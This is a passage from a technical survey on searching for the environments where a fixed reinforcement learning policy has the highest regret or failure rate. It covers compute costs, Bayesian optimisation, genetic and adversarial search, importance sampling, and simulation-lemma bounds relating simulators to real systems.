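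Chen and colleagues also prove that the worst-case variance approaches its minimum as the number n of policy updates grows, with an error proportional to 1/√n. The constant in this bound includes C²ᵀT³, where T is the number of steps per episode and C limits the probability ratio at each step. For C = 2 and T = 10, that factor is about a billion. The proof also assumes that step 1 finds a transition function close to the worst, but they show only that the search settles where small adjustments no longer help, which may not be the global maximum.

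For some sets of environments, no data-collecting policy has a lower worst-case variance than the tested policy itself. In the example with the doors, any policy that reduces the variance in one environment increases it in the other.

With a list of simulators, the searcher can't adjust the transition function as step 1 requires, but can run a short trial in every environment to measure each method's variance. If the simulators accept a random seed, a simpler technique may also help with regret: running the reference policy and the tested policy on the same seeds, so that both face the same random events. If their returns have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is one fifth of what independent runs would give.

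### What a full search costs

For K environments, the cost of the basic procedure is

K × (training + rollouts).

Suppose training a reference policy takes 7 million simulation steps, as it did for some of Lanier and colleagues' robots. Running each of the two policies for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps adds 0.2 million. Searching 100 environments takes 720 million steps, of which 97% go to training. Running the 6,640 episodes per policy from Hoeffding's inequality instead would add 13 million steps per environment, nearly twice as many as training takes. It therefore makes sense to use few rollouts at first and save the rest for the environments with the highest estimates.

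Uncertainty about the reward function multiplies the training required. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner adds a guess at the reward function after every round. In round k, it has k − 1 guesses and a best guess, so Algorithm 5 trains k policies in each environment it considers. The first round needs no search, so five rounds take 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 policy optimisations per environment, and m rounds take m(m + 1)/2 − 1, which grows quadratically.

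| Search | Policy optimisations |
|---|---|
| Five rounds, subsets of 5 environments | 70 |
| Five rounds, all 20 environments | 280 |
| Ten rounds, subsets of 10 environments | 540 |
| Ten rounds, all 20 environments | 1,080 |
| Fixed policy, known reward, all 20 environments | 20 |

These counts are calculated from the published algorithms, not reported in the paper, and they exclude reward learning, which trains further policies. The experiments used subsets of 5 environments for the robots and 10 for the maze. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a full run of five rounds took half a day to a day on one machine, depending on the robot. That is at most 10 to 20 minutes per optimisation, since the total includes reward learning. Considering all 20 environments would have taken at most two to four days.

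Much of this growth is avoidable. The earlier guesses don't change between rounds, so the best achievable values under them don't change either. A learner that stored these values would only have to train two policies per environment in each round, one for the newest guess and one for the new best guess. Searching all 20 environments for five rounds would then take 160 optimisations instead of 280, and the number would grow linearly with the number of rounds.

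### How fast simulators change the balance

With simulators that run on graphics cards, rollouts take much less time than training. In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues ran up to 25,000 grid mazes in parallel on one Nvidia L40S card in about the time it took to run a few hundred. Scoring the policy in a batch of mazes took 2.2 seconds, and training it between batches took 35 seconds.

Their settings imply 50 million simulation steps for scoring and 6.6 million for training. Scoring was therefore about 120 times faster per step. It doesn't require computing gradients, which determine how to change the policy, and it can run far more copies of the simulator at once.

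At these speeds, scoring a tested policy in 1,000 mazes takes a few seconds. If a reference policy for one maze needed 6.6 million steps, training one for each of the 1,000 mazes in turn would take almost ten hours. Faster simulators thus help least with training reference policies, which takes the most computing time in the search.

The time spent on rollouts isn't negligible in every task. When four robots shared a map, Rutherford and colleagues' method took 25 hours on a different graphics card, compared with 18 hours for ACCEL, which doesn't score such large batches. Running millions of steps per second also requires a simulator written for graphics cards. Someone given an ordinary program can run copies of it on several processors, but is unlikely to reach that speed.

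### Ways to train fewer or shorter

**Filtering with a proxy score.** The searcher uses the tested policy's own rollouts to give every environment a proxy score, then trains reference policies only where the score is high. Keeping 50 of 1,000 environments cuts the training compute by 95%. The filter misses the worst environment if its proxy score is low, and most such scores are low where the tested policy never succeeds. To check the filter, the searcher can also train reference policies in 59 environments chosen at random from the discarded 950. If none has a higher regret than the worst of the 50, the searcher can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the discarded environments do, assuming the training succeeded.

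If returns lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 1 minus the tested policy's value. The searcher can therefore start with the environments where the tested policy earns least and stop when this limit falls below the highest regret found so far. Apart from errors caused by rollout noise, this filter never discards the environment with the highest regret. In the three-maze example, the limit is about 0.30 for maze C, low enough to rule it out before any training there. The filter saves little training when the tested policy earns low returns almost everywhere.

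**Stopping early.** Training reference policies in 20 environments for 10 million steps each takes 200 million steps. The searcher could instead train all 20 for 1 million steps, continue the ten with the highest estimated regret to 2 million, five of those to 4 million and two to 10 million, for a total of 52 million. If the reference policy in the worst environment earns nothing until it has trained for 3 million steps, the first cut will probably remove that environment. Stopping is safe when an upper limit on the regret, such as the one above, shows that the environment can't be the worst.

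**Starting from a neighbouring environment's policy.** A reference policy trained for one level of friction probably needs little extra training for a slightly different level. But a small change in the environment can make a completely different route best. Suppose a bridge is closed in one environment, where the best policy takes a detour and earns 0.5. In the next environment the bridge is open, and crossing it would earn 0.9. A policy that has learned to take the detour may never try the bridge. If the tested policy also takes the detour, the estimated regret is 0 instead of 0.4. When each environment starts from the previous one's policy, the mistake can carry over to all the later environments. Training from scratch in a few environments can show whether this has happened.

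The searcher can also use neighbouring policies without further training, by running every reference policy in every environment and taking the best return in each. For 20 environments, running each policy for 100 episodes in each of the other 19 takes 38,000 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 38 million steps, compared with 140 million for training. The best policy in each environment then needs fresh rollouts.

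**Training one policy for all environments.** A single reference policy can receive the environment's parameters, such as friction and mass, along with its usual observations. After one long training run, it can act as a specialist in any environment in the set, even one it never trained in. But training usually maximises the average return, so the policy may perform poorly in rare environments. If it trains for 100 million steps spread evenly over 10,000 environments, it gets only ten episodes of 1,000 steps in each. It therefore has to rely on what it learned in other environments, and will probably fall furthest short in those least like the rest.

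This approach also needs parameters that describe how the environments differ. For a list of unrelated simulators, the only parameter available is each simulator's number on the list, which doesn't show which simulators are alike. Even with good parameters, the estimates from a shared policy are best used to draw up a shortlist. Further training in each shortlisted environment can then raise estimates that were too low, but it can't correct the estimate for an environment left off the list because the shared policy failed there.

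## Directed search for bad environments

A directed search uses the scores of the environments it has already tested to choose the next one, whereas random sampling ignores them. If a walking robot does badly at a friction of 0.2, for example, the search might try 0.1 and 0.3 before 0.9. This requires fewer tests when similar environments have similar scores, and each test avoided means one fewer reference policy to train.

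Most directed methods come from safety testing of cars, aircraft and robots. They look for failures, such as crashes or falls, instead of high regret. A searcher can adapt many of these methods by replacing the failure signal with estimated regret.

### One failure, the likeliest failure or the failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The answers can differ, as in this example of an outdoor delivery robot.

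| Ground | Share of trips | Chance of a fall | Falls as a share of all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Wet leaves | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Dry | 94.9% | 0% | 0% |

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that a searcher who knew the chance of failure in every environment would minimise the expected number of tests needed to find a failure by repeating the environment where that chance is highest. For the robot, that environment is ice. However, wet leaves cause five times as many falls as ice overall, because the robot walks on them much more often. The overall failure rate is 0.6%, but someone who knew only about the falls on ice would estimate it at 0.1%.

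Searching for the worst environment is closest to the first task, but it can't stop at the first failure, because there may be a worse environment.

The three tasks also need different scores. A pass-or-fail result gives the search no direction until something fails, so testers prefer a graded score, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. For finding the most likely failure, Corso and colleagues describe a score that equals the safety margin while the system is safe and the negative of the scenario's probability once it fails. Minimising this score leads the search first to a failure, then to more likely ones.

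### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is designed for expensive tests. It starts with the range of each environment parameter, a few scored environments, and an assumption about how quickly scores change as the parameters change. It then repeats three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the scores. For each untested environment x, the model gives a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which grows with distance from the tested environments.
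2. Test the environment with the highest μ(x) + λσ(x), where λ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain environments.
3. Add the new score to the data.

When the budget runs out, the method returns the environment with the highest score. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of any group of environments as jointly normal. Let m be the score expected before any test, y the list of observed scores, K the matrix of covariances between tested environments, and k(x) the list of covariances between x and each of them. Then

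μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

In the following example, friction ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The searcher initially expects a regret of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and assumes that the correlation between the regrets in two environments is exp(−distance/0.5). The searcher has already measured a regret of 0.30 at friction 0.2 and 0.10 at friction 0.8.

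Friction 0 is 0.2 from the nearest tested environment, so the correlation is exp(−0.4) = 0.67. The predicted regret is 0.2 + 0.67 × (0.30 − 0.2) = 0.267, and the standard deviation is 0.1 × √(1 − 0.67²) = 0.074. The score at friction 0.8 has no effect here because, with this type of correlation, only the nearest tested environment on each side matters. With λ = 2, the search compares these values.

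| Friction | Predicted regret | Standard deviation | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 0.074 | 0.415 |
| 0.1 | 0.282 | 0.057 | 0.397 |
| 0.3 | 0.265 | 0.056 | 0.376 |
| 0.4 | 0.232 | 0.070 | 0.371 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.073 | 0.347 |
| 1.0 | 0.133 | 0.074 | 0.281 |

The search tests friction 0 first. The regret there is 0, because no policy can walk without friction. This result lowers μ + 2σ at friction 0.1 from 0.397 to 0.240 and leaves the values above 0.2 unchanged, so the search tests friction 0.3 second.

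The method fails when scores change faster than the model assumes. The search can miss a narrow peak in regret between two tested environments, because the model predicts moderate regret there with little uncertainty. An inaccurate score can also distort the model's predictions for a whole region. If the reference policy at friction 0.3 trained badly, the resulting low estimate of regret would steer the search away from neighbouring environments too. The number of parameters also limits the method. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019) note in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian optimisation has rarely succeeded with more than twenty.

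In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to pass-or-fail results. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests. Sampling from the conditions expected in normal flights would have found about six failures.

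Part of that advantage comes from leaving the normal flight conditions, which doesn't require a directed search. Moss and colleagues also compared their method with uniform sampling over the whole parameter range on three artificial problems. The share of tests that produced a failure was 34% with uniform sampling and 59% with their method in one problem, 5% and 48% in another, and 6% and 46% in the third. The gain was much smaller in the first problem, where failures were already common under uniform sampling.

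### Mutation of bad environments

A genetic algorithm starts with a set of scored environments. In each round it keeps the ones where the policy performs worst, makes copies with small random changes, sometimes combines parts of two environments, and scores the results. After the last round it returns the worst environments it has found. ACCEL, one of the curriculum methods described earlier, changes stored environments in a similar way.

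Mutation requires no statistical model, so it works for mazes and obstacle layouts, where distance between environments is hard to define. For numerical parameters, a more refined version called CMA-ES draws each batch of environments from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those in which the policy performed worst.

The method depends on a useful starting point. *MARL-OT* (2025), which tests driving policies in simulated traffic, explains that if the first generation contains no safety violation, random changes may never bring the search closer to one. This applies mainly to pass-or-fail scores, since a graded score can distinguish a near miss from a safe drive.

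Even a graded score may not help if a failure requires two changes at once. Suppose a robot has learned two routes to its goal but not a third. Blocking either learned route barely affects its performance, but blocking both leaves it stuck. A search that changes one wall at a time and keeps only changes that raise the regret would discard the first block, so it would never try both together.

The opposite problem arises once a search finds a bad environment, because the policy tends to fail in the same way in copies of that environment. In one experiment in *DreamTest* (2026), which combines search with a learned model of the environment, a genetic algorithm found 36.8 failures on average, but 33.0 of these were exact repeats. A less accurate model sometimes led to more varied failures, because its errors pushed the search away from failures it had already found.

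### An adversary trained by reinforcement learning

Some simulators let a second program control part of the environment, such as the wind or the other drivers. The searcher can train this program as an adversary while keeping the tested policy fixed. At each step, the adversary observes the state and chooses a disturbance. It receives a reward if the tested policy fails, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more reward. The search produces the trained adversary and the failures it caused.

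An adversary can react during the episode. For example, a simulated driver can brake just after the tested car starts to change lanes. A genetic algorithm that sets only the starting positions has to arrange this situation in advance.

Adaptive stress testing extends this method to search for the most likely failure. It needs a probability for each disturbance but not the simulator's transition probabilities. At every step, the adversary's reward includes the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. If the episode ends without a failure, the adversary receives a large penalty. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so the best adversary chooses the most probable sequence that causes a failure.

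Suppose that at each of ten steps, a pedestrian walks normally with probability 0.99 and jumps sideways with probability 0.01. One collision requires three jumps and another requires one. The adversary's rewards are −13.9 for the first and −4.7 for the second, so it learns to cause the second, which is 9,801 times as likely.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that methods that search for individual failures, including this one, tend to settle on one failure and leave the others unexplored. As with the drug-schedule adversary described earlier, weak training also makes the tested policy look safer than it is.

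If the candidate environments are fixed, an adversary that acts at every step may find a failure that occurs in none of them, because it can change the environment during an episode. Letting the adversary choose only once, at the start, prevents this, but the adversary can then no longer react to the policy. An adversary may also cause failures that no policy could avoid, such as a car swerving into the tested car from a metre away, so its reward has to exclude these failures or use regret.

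### A predictor learned from weaker agents

If the tested policy almost never fails, a search can learn little from its results. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind solved this problem for two simulated tasks by learning from earlier versions of the same agent. In the driving task, a car had to follow a racing track without hitting a wall, and the searcher chose the shape of the track. In the humanoid task, a simulated body with 21 joints had to stay upright, and the searcher chose its starting pose, so all the humanoid environments had the same transition function.

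After about 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell once in every 110,000 episodes. Testing it for another 300,000 episodes would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. Training a neural network to predict falls requires many examples of them, so collecting enough from the finished agent would have taken far more episodes than training the agent did.

During training, however, the agent had fallen much more often. The researchers recorded each training episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent added to its actions, and whether it failed. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed too often for its failures to be informative. They then trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the first three variables.

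To search for a failure, they repeated two steps until the agent failed:

1. Draw 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, and use the network to predict the probability of failure in each.
2. Run the finished agent in the one with the highest prediction.

Drawing a new random batch each time keeps the search from returning to one environment where the network wrongly predicts failure. The table shows the median number of episodes before a failure, based on five agents per task.

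| Task | Random search | Search with the predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The reductions ranged from 65-fold to 250-fold in driving and from 2,100-fold to 3,800-fold in the humanoid task. They were smaller in computing time because the network also had to be trained, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With training included, the search was 27 times faster than random search in driving and 61 times faster in the humanoid task, where random search took 77 hours.

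A simpler method reran the starting conditions in which the agent had failed during training. It reduced the median for the humanoid to about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starting poses and still fell from others, so the method had to use random search instead. The predictor could still find failures because it generalises from the old poses to similar new ones.

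This approach assumes that the failures of weaker agents are related to those of the finished agent. In the ideal case, the probability of failure is a product g(x)h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of environment x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. The same environments are then hardest for every agent. If a weaker agent fails 1,000 times as often, it provides examples of hard environments 1,000 times as fast. Errors in the network's estimate of h don't harm the search, because h doesn't affect how the environments rank by difficulty.

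If the finished agent instead fails in new ways, the predictor steers the search toward environments the agent has already mastered. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient in this case. The approach also requires records from training, which an outside tester with only the finished policy may not have.

The predictor estimates failure rather than regret. The two are close in the humanoid task because the starting poses came from another agent's successful episodes, so it was possible to stay upright from them. If the set included infeasible environments, the predictor would rank those highest.

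### Estimating the probability of failure

Importance sampling, which the previous section used to choose actions, can also be used to choose environments. The searcher tests difficult environments more often than they occur in reality. If environment x occurs with probability p(x) and the searcher tests it with probability q(x), a failure in x has a weight of p(x)/q(x). The average weight over all tests, counting tests without a failure as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate as long as the searcher has some chance of testing each environment in which failure is possible.

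Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure in environment x.

| Kind | Share in reality | Probability of failure | Share of tests | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 4% | 16.8% | 0.06 |
| Easy | 99% | 0.01% | 83.2% | 1.19 |

Compared with random sampling, the searcher sees about 14 times as many failures, and the variance is 28% as large. Testing in proportion to p(x)f(x) would produce 64 times as many failures but would not reduce the variance. Failures in easy environments would be very rare in the tests, and each one would count as 4.99 failures, so the estimate would depend heavily on whether one appeared.

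In practice f is unknown, so Uesato and colleagues use the network's prediction instead. They draw environments at random and accept each with a probability equal to the square root of the network's prediction for it. Prediction errors increase the variance but don't bias the estimate, as long as no prediction is zero.

In driving, directed search needed 750 episodes to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, compared with 11,000 for random sampling. In the humanoid task, directed search needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are far smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to account for every common kind of failure.

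Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. When evaluated with random sampling, 36 of the versions never failed, so there was no way to rank them. The version chosen using the predictor-based estimates was over three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen using random sampling.

Moss and colleagues show even more clearly that finding many failures doesn't guarantee a good estimate. They compared their method's three rules for choosing the next test on a problem with two separate failure regions. Each version ran 90 tests, and the results are averages over five runs.

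| Rule for choosing the next test | Tests that found a failure | Error in the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explore where the model is uncertain | 4% | 4% |
| Refine the boundary of a known failure region | 41% | 94% |
| Sample the predicted failure regions | 71% | 22% |
| All three in turn | 30% | 4% |

Sampling the predicted failure regions found 16 times as many failures as exploration, but the error in its estimate was five times as large. Refining the boundary did worst because it tended to concentrate on one region.

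For sequences of disturbances, Delecki and colleagues train a network to choose a distribution of disturbances for each state. The network learns to imitate sequences that failed or came close to failing. A failure's weight is the product, over all steps, of the disturbance's real probability divided by its probability under the network. As in the previous section, the searcher doesn't need to know the simulator's transition probabilities.

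They compared four methods, each with 50,000 episodes, on systems that fail in 2 to 7 of every 100,000 episodes. The table shows the average size of the error over ten trials, as a percentage of the true failure rate.

| Method | Pendulum | Pedestrian crossing | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 81 | 28 | 54 | 74 |
| Distribution learned by reinforcement learning | 47 | 41 | 91 | 94 |
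| Cross-entropy method | 53 | 22 | 26 | 113 |
| Delecki and colleagues' method | 6 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

Random sampling had a lower average error than the reinforcement learning method on three of the four systems, but the results varied so much between trials that these differences are uncertain. Random sampling found only one to three failures per trial on average, but its estimate is unbiased. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts a distribution towards the worst results, learned to push the pendulum over in only one of the two directions it could fall, and its estimate of the pendulum's failure rate was about half the true rate.

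### Incremental worst-case search

Developers who want to improve a policy can alternate between searching for a bad environment and training against it. The incremental worst-case search of Zouitine and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train a policy in one environment and record the best achievable value after each action in each state.
2. For each state and action, take the lowest of these values over all the environments found so far. Form a new policy that chooses the action for which this lowest value is highest.
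3. Search the whole set for the environment in which the new policy has the lowest value.
4. If the policy earns about as much there as step 2 predicted, stop. Otherwise, train in that environment, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Adding an environment can only lower the values in step 2, so they eventually settle. But they may settle above the true worst-case value if step 3 misses a bad environment. The search can also stop too early if step 3 returns an environment that is already on the list.

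This appears to have happened in an experiment with a humanoid robot that learned to stand up. In all ten runs, the first search found the same environment, where the return was about 57,000. Four runs stopped after one round because the second search found this environment again. The other six runs found new environments, and their lowest returns rose to between 69,000 and 75,000.

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) combines both steps in one training run. Its value network takes the environment's parameters as an additional input, so the algorithm can calculate which small change to the parameters would lower the predicted value most. The algorithm makes that change while also improving the policy.

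This search can get stuck at parameters that are worse than their neighbours but not the worst overall. The policy then becomes robust near that point and may perform poorly elsewhere. Tanabe and colleagues therefore keep several candidate environments and update only the one that currently looks worst. If a candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst, they replace it with a random one. Someone testing a fixed policy could use the same precaution.

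### Comparisons with random search

*Dynasto* (2026) compares methods for causing crashes in simulated traffic, with 4,000 tests each. It counts only valid and distinct failures. Searching the starting conditions with a genetic algorithm found more of these than searching them at random, with large effect sizes. Dynasto's full method first trains an adversary, then replays its actions while a genetic algorithm varies the starting conditions. This found up to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone. A genetic algorithm without an adversary also outperformed an earlier adversary whose reward didn't distinguish valid failures from others.

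The results in *MARL-OT* depend on how common failures are. When several vehicles merged into a narrower road, random search caused a safety violation in 5.4% of cases. At that rate, 54 random tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one violation, so a directed search can save few tests. In three less dangerous scenarios, random search and genetic search both caused violations in less than 1% of cases, while trained adversaries caused them consistently more often. These rates don't account for the training the adversaries needed.

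With only two or three parameters, testing the points on a regular grid can work as well as a directed search. Zouitine and colleagues compared a grid with CMA-ES in step 3 of their method on 11 robot tasks. They scaled the results so that a policy trained only in the default environment scored 0 and Tanabe and colleagues' method scored 1. The grid version averaged 2.04 and the CMA-ES version 1.88. The final evaluation also used a grid, which may have favoured the grid version. As the number of parameters grows, a grid requires too many evaluations to be practical.

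With 50 tests in the real simulator, *DreamTest* found 29% more new failures than the strongest competing directed method in a parking task, 22% more with a humanoid and 79% more with a small self-driving car. The humanoid difference was not statistically significant.

*SimFusion* (2026) uses a fast simulator and an accurate one to test driving software. A classifier trained on scenarios run in both lets the search skip many of the accurate runs. The search found failures up to three times as fast as one that used only the accurate simulator. In one case study, each confirmed failure took 44 seconds on average, or 62 seconds including the classifier's training time spread over six searches. A competing method that predicted results with a learned model took 99 seconds.

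These studies all measure failures or returns, and none measures how often a search finds the environment with the highest regret. A method that learns from thousands of crashes may need too much computation when each score requires training a reference policy. Bayesian optimisation suits regret better because it can start from a handful of scores, but only if the environments can be described by a few meaningful parameters.

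### When earlier results give no hint

In the hardest case, one environment in a million is bad, each is equally likely to be the bad one, and all the others give the same score. Each unsuccessful test rules out one environment but doesn't show which of the rest is bad. A directed search can do no better than test the environments in some order without repeats, which takes about 500,000 tests on average, while random sampling with repeats takes a million. With a budget of 10,000 tests, the directed search has a 1% chance of finding the bad environment and random sampling has a 0.995% chance.

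Finding the bad environment takes far fewer tests if its neighbours also have higher regret. Suppose the environments differ in one parameter, and regret rises steadily towards the bad environment over a range of 10,000 neighbours. Random sampling finds this range after about 100 tests on average, and a search that repeatedly narrows the range then needs a few dozen more to reach the bad environment.

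Hints can also come from sources other than neighbouring environments. Uesato and colleagues' finished humanoid agents were close to the hardest case because they almost never failed, but the training records of weaker versions showed where to look. *SimFusion* used additional information from a simulator that needs less compute. Neither source would help find a failure that does not appear in it.

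Since the searcher can't know beforehand whether the hints are reliable, it makes sense to use part of the simulation budget for random sampling. Uesato and colleagues note that running both methods in parallel takes at most twice as much simulation as random sampling alone. The guarantee from the section on subsets still applies to the randomly sampled environments, but not to those that the directed search chose.

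## What the worst simulator says about the real environment

Even if the search correctly identifies the candidate environment in which the tested policy has the highest regret, the real robot or building where the policy will run probably has a transition function that doesn't match any candidate exactly. If the real transition function is close to a candidate's, the policy's values in the two environments can differ only by a limited amount. That bound is useful for short tasks but very loose for long ones.

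### How much the value can change

Suppose two environments have the same rewards, and for each state and action, the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities add up to at most e. If e = 0.01, switching from one environment to the other moves at most 0.005 of the probability to different next states.

Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that the tested policy moves from state s to state x in the two environments, and let V_P and V_Q be its values there. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the immediate reward and leaves

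V_P(s) − V_Q(s) = γ Σₓ P(x) [V_P(x) − V_Q(x)] + γ Σₓ [P(x) − Q(x)] V_Q(x).

Let D be the largest difference between V_P and V_Q at any state. The sum with V_P(x) − V_Q(x) is an average of such differences, so it is at most D. The other sum is the effect of moving up to e/2 of the probability between next states. If rewards span a range of width w, the values of two states differ by at most w/(1 − γ), so this sum is at most ew/(2(1 − γ)). Therefore D ≤ γD + γew/(2(1 − γ)), which gives

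D ≤ γew / (2(1 − γ)²).

This result is known as the simulation lemma. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because an error can occur at every step and affect all later rewards.

The derivation is too pessimistic for long tasks. It lets another e/2 of the probability go astray at every step, even in episodes that have already gone astray. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the state distributions in the two environments overlap. The overlap after t steps is at least (1 − e/2)ᵗ. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

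D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)).

For e = 0.01, the two bounds are as follows.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |

No smaller bound holds in general. In effect, Lobel and Parr prove this with the machine from the section on known transition probabilities, which earns 1 per step until it fails. If the machine never fails in the simulator but has a 0.5% chance of failing at each step in reality, its value at γ = 0.99 is 100 in the simulator and 66.9 in reality.

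### Why the bound doubles for regret

Regret is the best achievable value minus the tested policy's value, and both can differ between the simulator and the real environment. The best achievable value differs by at most D, because the best policy for either environment loses at most D in the other. If the best achievable value is D higher in the real environment and the tested policy's value is D lower, regret is 2D higher. With Lobel and Parr's bound and e = 0.01, 2D is 0.86 at γ = 0.9 and 66.2 at γ = 0.99.

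A single D would not be enough. Suppose a policy chooses one of two machines at the start, and both fail with probability 0.5% per step in the simulator. The choice doesn't matter there, so regret is zero. In reality, the chosen machine fails with probability 1% per step and the other never fails. At γ = 0.99, the policy earns 50.3, while choosing the other machine would earn 100. Its regret is 49.7, which is more than D (33.1).

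### Why the actual change may be much smaller

The bound assumes that the environments differ by e in every state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves a version that weights the difference in each state by how often the policy visits it, discounting later visits. If the two environments differ only on a staircase that accounts for 2% of these discounted visits, the bound falls from 49.5 to 0.99.

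For regret, the searcher also has to consider states that a better policy would visit. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) bounds the real regret of a policy that is optimal in a learned simulator. The bound has one term for simulator errors on that policy's path and another for errors on the path of the policy that is best in reality.

The change is also small if probability moves between states of similar value. When the possible next states differ in value by at most 1, the bound at γ = 0.99 falls from 49.5 to about 0.5. Errors that raise the value in some states can also cancel errors that lower it in others.

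When two environments are deterministic, e reaches its maximum of 2 even if they differ only slightly, as with the two friction levels in the earlier example. Lobel and Parr's bound is then 99 out of 100, which can be far too large. Dann and colleagues give another bound that uses the Wasserstein distance, which is 1 mm if the real robot ends each step 1 mm from where the simulator predicts. This bound is 9.9 if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre and each displacement persists without growing.

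Extending the result from the simulator to the real environment requires the value to change smoothly from state to state. Dann and colleagues prove that it does if small differences between states grow by less than a factor of 1/γ per step, which is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. The differences may well grow faster than that when a robot is losing its balance.

### When the candidate set omits the real environment

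If the policy has low regret in every candidate, the searcher can conclude something about the real environment only by assuming that it resembles one of them. Suppose the highest regret is 0.3 and the real environment is within e = 0.01 of a candidate. The policy's real regret is then at most 0.3 + 0.86 = 1.16 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, but it could be as high as 66.5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99.

The assumption is hard to check. Even for an action with only two possible outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 74,000 trials in one state to estimate the probabilities closely enough for e = 0.01 with 95% confidence.

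Methods that train against the worst case rely on a similar assumption. Tanabe and colleagues assume that some setting of their simulator's parameters reproduces the real environment. They suggest this is reasonable for mass-produced robot arms with small manufacturing differences, or for an arm that ages slowly. But the real environment may differ in a way that none of the parameters represent. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) analysed a recording of a simulated four-legged robot whose joints followed commands about 80 milliseconds late. Searching thousands of combinations of mass and friction would not reveal a policy's sensitivity to this delay if the joints responded immediately in every simulation.

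If the policy's average return on the real system under ordinary conditions is clearly below the lowest average return in the candidate set, no candidate matches the real environment. A return within the candidates' range doesn't prove that one does, because different environments can produce the same return. The uncertainty sets described earlier allow for unknown deviations from a nominal simulator, but only up to a size the searcher chooses.

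### When the worst case is a simulator fault

A simulator fault can raise the estimated regret in two ways. It can make the tested policy fail, for example by letting the robot's foot sink into a floor that should be solid. It can also let the reference policy earn a return that is impossible in reality, for example by vibrating its legs to slide without friction. If the tested policy earns 0.4 and the reference policy exploits such a fault to earn 0.9, the estimated regret is 0.5, even if no policy could earn more than 0.4 in reality.

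Searching for the maximum makes this problem worse. If 5 of 1,000 simulators have faults that each add 0.5 to the regret, and regret in the others never exceeds 0.4, the five faulty simulators will rank highest. Training the reference policies better normally makes regret estimates more accurate, but it also makes the policies better at exploiting faults.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when one policy is better than another under one transition function but worse under a second. If policies may change their behaviour from step to step, such a pair always exists, unless all policies rank the same way under both transition functions or all have the same value under one of them. The paper extends this result to many smaller sets of policies. In a regret search, such a reversal means the reference policy beats the tested policy in the simulator but does worse in reality.

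A reversal is impossible if the reference policy's advantage in the simulator is more than 2D, because each policy's value changes by at most D. At γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, an advantage of 1 therefore guarantees that the reference policy is also better in reality. At γ = 0.99, the advantage would have to exceed 66.2.

### Replaying the failure

To check whether a failure is an artefact of one simulator, the searcher can set up a second simulator with the same starting state and environment parameters, such as friction and mass. The searcher should run the policy there instead of replaying its recorded actions, because small differences between the simulators soon make those actions unsuitable. If the searcher is measuring regret, the reference policy has to run there too.

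| Tested policy in the second simulator | Reference policy there | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The tested policy has a real weakness |
| Succeeds | Succeeds or fails | The failure depends on a detail of the original simulator |
| Fails | Fails | Unclear: the task may be impossible, or the reference policy may have exploited a fault |

If both fail, the searcher can train a new reference policy in the second simulator. If that policy succeeds, the weakness is probably real.

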